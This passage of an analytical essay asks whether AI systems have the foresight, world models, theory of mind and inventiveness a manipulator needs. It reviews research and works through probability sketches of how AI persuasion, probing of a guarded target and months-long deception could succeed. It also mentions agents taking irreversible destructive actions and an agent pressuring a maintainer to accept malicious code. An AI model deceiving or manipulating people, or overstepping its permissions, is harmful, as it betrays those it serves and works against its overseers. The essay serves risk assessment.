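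Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B both seem to look ahead, and one good example is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot do so in principle. But choosing a word about eight tokens in advance is a very short plan, and it concerns the model's own text, whereas a manipulator has to predict what somebody else will do.

Language models can also simulate actions in writing. *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, in which a language model writes out what would happen if it clicked each of several links, then chooses one. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only reacted to the current page. This kind of counterfactual simulation doesn't require a hidden plan inside the model.

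*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. The proof recovers that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a button sometimes turns on a light. An agent that will press it ten times can bet that the light will come on at least seven times or that it will come on at most six. A competent agent takes the likelier bet. An observer can then estimate how often the light comes on by moving the dividing line and noting where the agent changes its bet.

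If the theorem's assumptions hold, LeCun's claim that agents lack world models cannot be true of agents that are good at many different long tasks. It could still be true of existing agents if they are not general enough for the theorem to apply. The proof shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed for a simulation, not that the agent ever runs one.

### The bucket of water

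Adjaoute's example requires much less than months of planning. The closest published test is in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, where Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday situations and two possible ways to complete each. In one, a glass stands on a table, Ali bumps something, and the glass breaks. The test-taker chooses whether Ali bumped the glass or a lamp. People chose correctly 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, while guessing would score 50%.

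A model with these scores can very probably say that running with a full bucket will spill water, although the test did not include a bucket. Adjaoute's office worker goes further by objecting before anybody asks. An AI agent would likewise have to notice the problem while carrying out the order. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that agents have taken irreversible, destructive actions, which suggests that they do not always foresee the damage or do not always act on what they foresee.

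Studdiford and Lupyan do not think their results show that people or models were using world models. Small changes in wording led both to give wrong answers. Both correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but many also said the soup would get warmer when it was on the table. The researchers also disrupted different groups of artificial neurons inside models, and found that neurons responding to the particular objects in a story contributed more to humanlike answers than neurons responding to its abstract structure.

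They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. If so, the office worker may foresee the splash because the situation resembles earlier spills, and Adjaoute's contrast between people and computers is much weaker. The conclusion is less certain for the best models. The model that matched people most closely got only 61% of the answers right. The most accurate models resembled people less, so they may reach their answers differently.

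### New ideas

Inventiveness is hard to test because nobody can check an idea against everything ever written. Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, compared a poem that a person had worked on for months with one that a language model wrote from the same prompt in a few seconds. Two expert poets also compared the poems. The person drew on memories and on emotional reactions to seemingly unrelated experiences. The model's poem was reasonably coherent and kept to a regular metre and rhyme. Because the comparison includes only one poem from each, it can reveal differences in how the poems were written, but not how often people or models produce something original.

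A more common complaint is that language models all give much the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued this about open-ended requests, which have many good answers. In its best-known example, many models' replies to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled what each reply compared time to and found that the replies did not fit well into two groups. They also objected that the original paper had judged similarity by comparing replies with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the instructions made the replies more varied. They do not claim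 to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

A manipulator doesn't necessarily need variety. A swindler can tell every victim the same story, as long as the victims don't talk to each other. If models do tend to use the same few scripts, this may help people defend themselves, because a warning about one model's tricks would apply to the others.

The answer also depends on whether an idea has to be new to the world or only to the system. People already knew how to find diamonds in Minecraft, but Dreamer worked it out without their help. The adversary that hid the other option's rewards also had no examples of that trick to copy. So Premise 2 is false, at least in games, if an idea only has to be new to the system. It is harder to show that a system has had an idea that is new to the world, but a manipulator can usually use an old trick instead.

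### Four tasks, from a sales message to a long deception

So some machines have some of these abilities. How much these abilities would help a manipulator depends on how many attempts it gets and how much its target reveals.

A sales message sent to thousands of customers requires the least imagination. Once somebody has supplied alternative messages, trial and error can find the one that sells best without using any of the four abilities. The strongest evidence from human participants comes from the task with shapes. After training, the adversary in that task received no information about the person, although it had practised on a model of people during training.

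Simulation would still save the shop time and money. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026) proposes a world model for marketing that includes counterfactual inference, which estimates what would have happened under a different choice. It could estimate, for instance, what a customer would have bought without a discount. A shop that trusted the estimates could discard most of its bad messages before sending any.

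In a chat with a stranger who cooperates, the persuader has the stranger's help but only one conversation. In MindGames, o3 persuaded such people about as well as humans did. The task requires relevant arguments, which a language model can produce without a strong theory of mind because it has learned what people usually say in reply to remarks like the stranger's.

Foresight adds something even so. Suppose a system drafts 12 replies whose effects on the listener vary with a standard deviation of σ points, and predicts those effects with a correlation of ρ. If the effects follow a bell curve, sending the draft with the highest prediction improves on a random draft by about

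1.63 × ρ × σ

points on average. With σ at 2 and ρ at 0.5, the gain is 1.6 points. With ρ at zero, a dozen drafts are no better than one, so the gain comes entirely from predicting the listener's reaction. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing replies this way accounted for about a third of a small model's final effect on opinions.

A guarded person is harder to manipulate because the persuader has to find out what that person wants. Suppose there are eight equally likely aims and an appeal works only if it fits the right one. A persuader who guesses succeeds one time in eight, or 12.5%. Three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities would identify the aim if the person answered truthfully. If each answer is truthful only 80% of the time, all three are truthful with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, which is about four times the success rate of guessing.

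The persuader therefore has to choose useful questions, remember the answers, and base its appeal on them. This requires at least a simple form of planning theory of mind, as o3's failure against the bot that volunteered nothing suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) adds mathematical support by extending the earlier theorem to environments that an agent can only partly observe. But the theorem applies to broadly competent agents, and an AI running a narrow swindle could succeed with three fixed questions that had worked on other people.

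A swindler who does not care whom he cheats can avoid this difficulty by calling the next number when a guarded person hangs up. Theory of mind becomes important when the target is a specific person, such as the one official who can approve a payment.

The most demanding task is to deceive somebody for months when the first serious mistake would end the deception, because the deceiver can't use trial and error on the target. Suppose the deception takes 100 exchanges, and the deceiver predicts each reaction correctly 99% of the time. If one wrong prediction were enough to expose the deception, the chance of lasting to the end would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% accuracy, the chance would be 0.6%. A real deceiver could repair some mistakes, but would have to predict what would restore the victim's trust.

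This task needs both counterfactual simulation and theory of mind. It may also need some inventiveness, because the victim will eventually ask questions that no script covers. The theorem about general agents assumes reliable success at many long tasks, so it supports the claim that this task needs a predictive model, but it does not rule out succeeding by luck without one.

An AI system can still prepare for such a task without having attempted it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings of Minecraft. It learned a world model from the recordings and practised inside that model. It then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised there. Accounts of past frauds and love affairs might serve a similar purpose for a language model.

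People are much harder to simulate than Minecraft, which has fixed rules. CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes in *From language models to world models* that simulators such as Genie 2 could produce only one or two minutes of continuous play and lacked long-term reasoning. Newer simulators may last longer. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained to predict what happens next could keep track of a simulated text environment over long stretches. Their performance depended on how complex the environment was and whether their training had covered the relevant behaviour. Training is unlikely to cover one person's reactions over several months well.

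Nobody appears to have tested an AI system on a deception of this length, and a test on people unaware of it would be hard to do ethically. The nearest real case is the agent's failed attempt to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.
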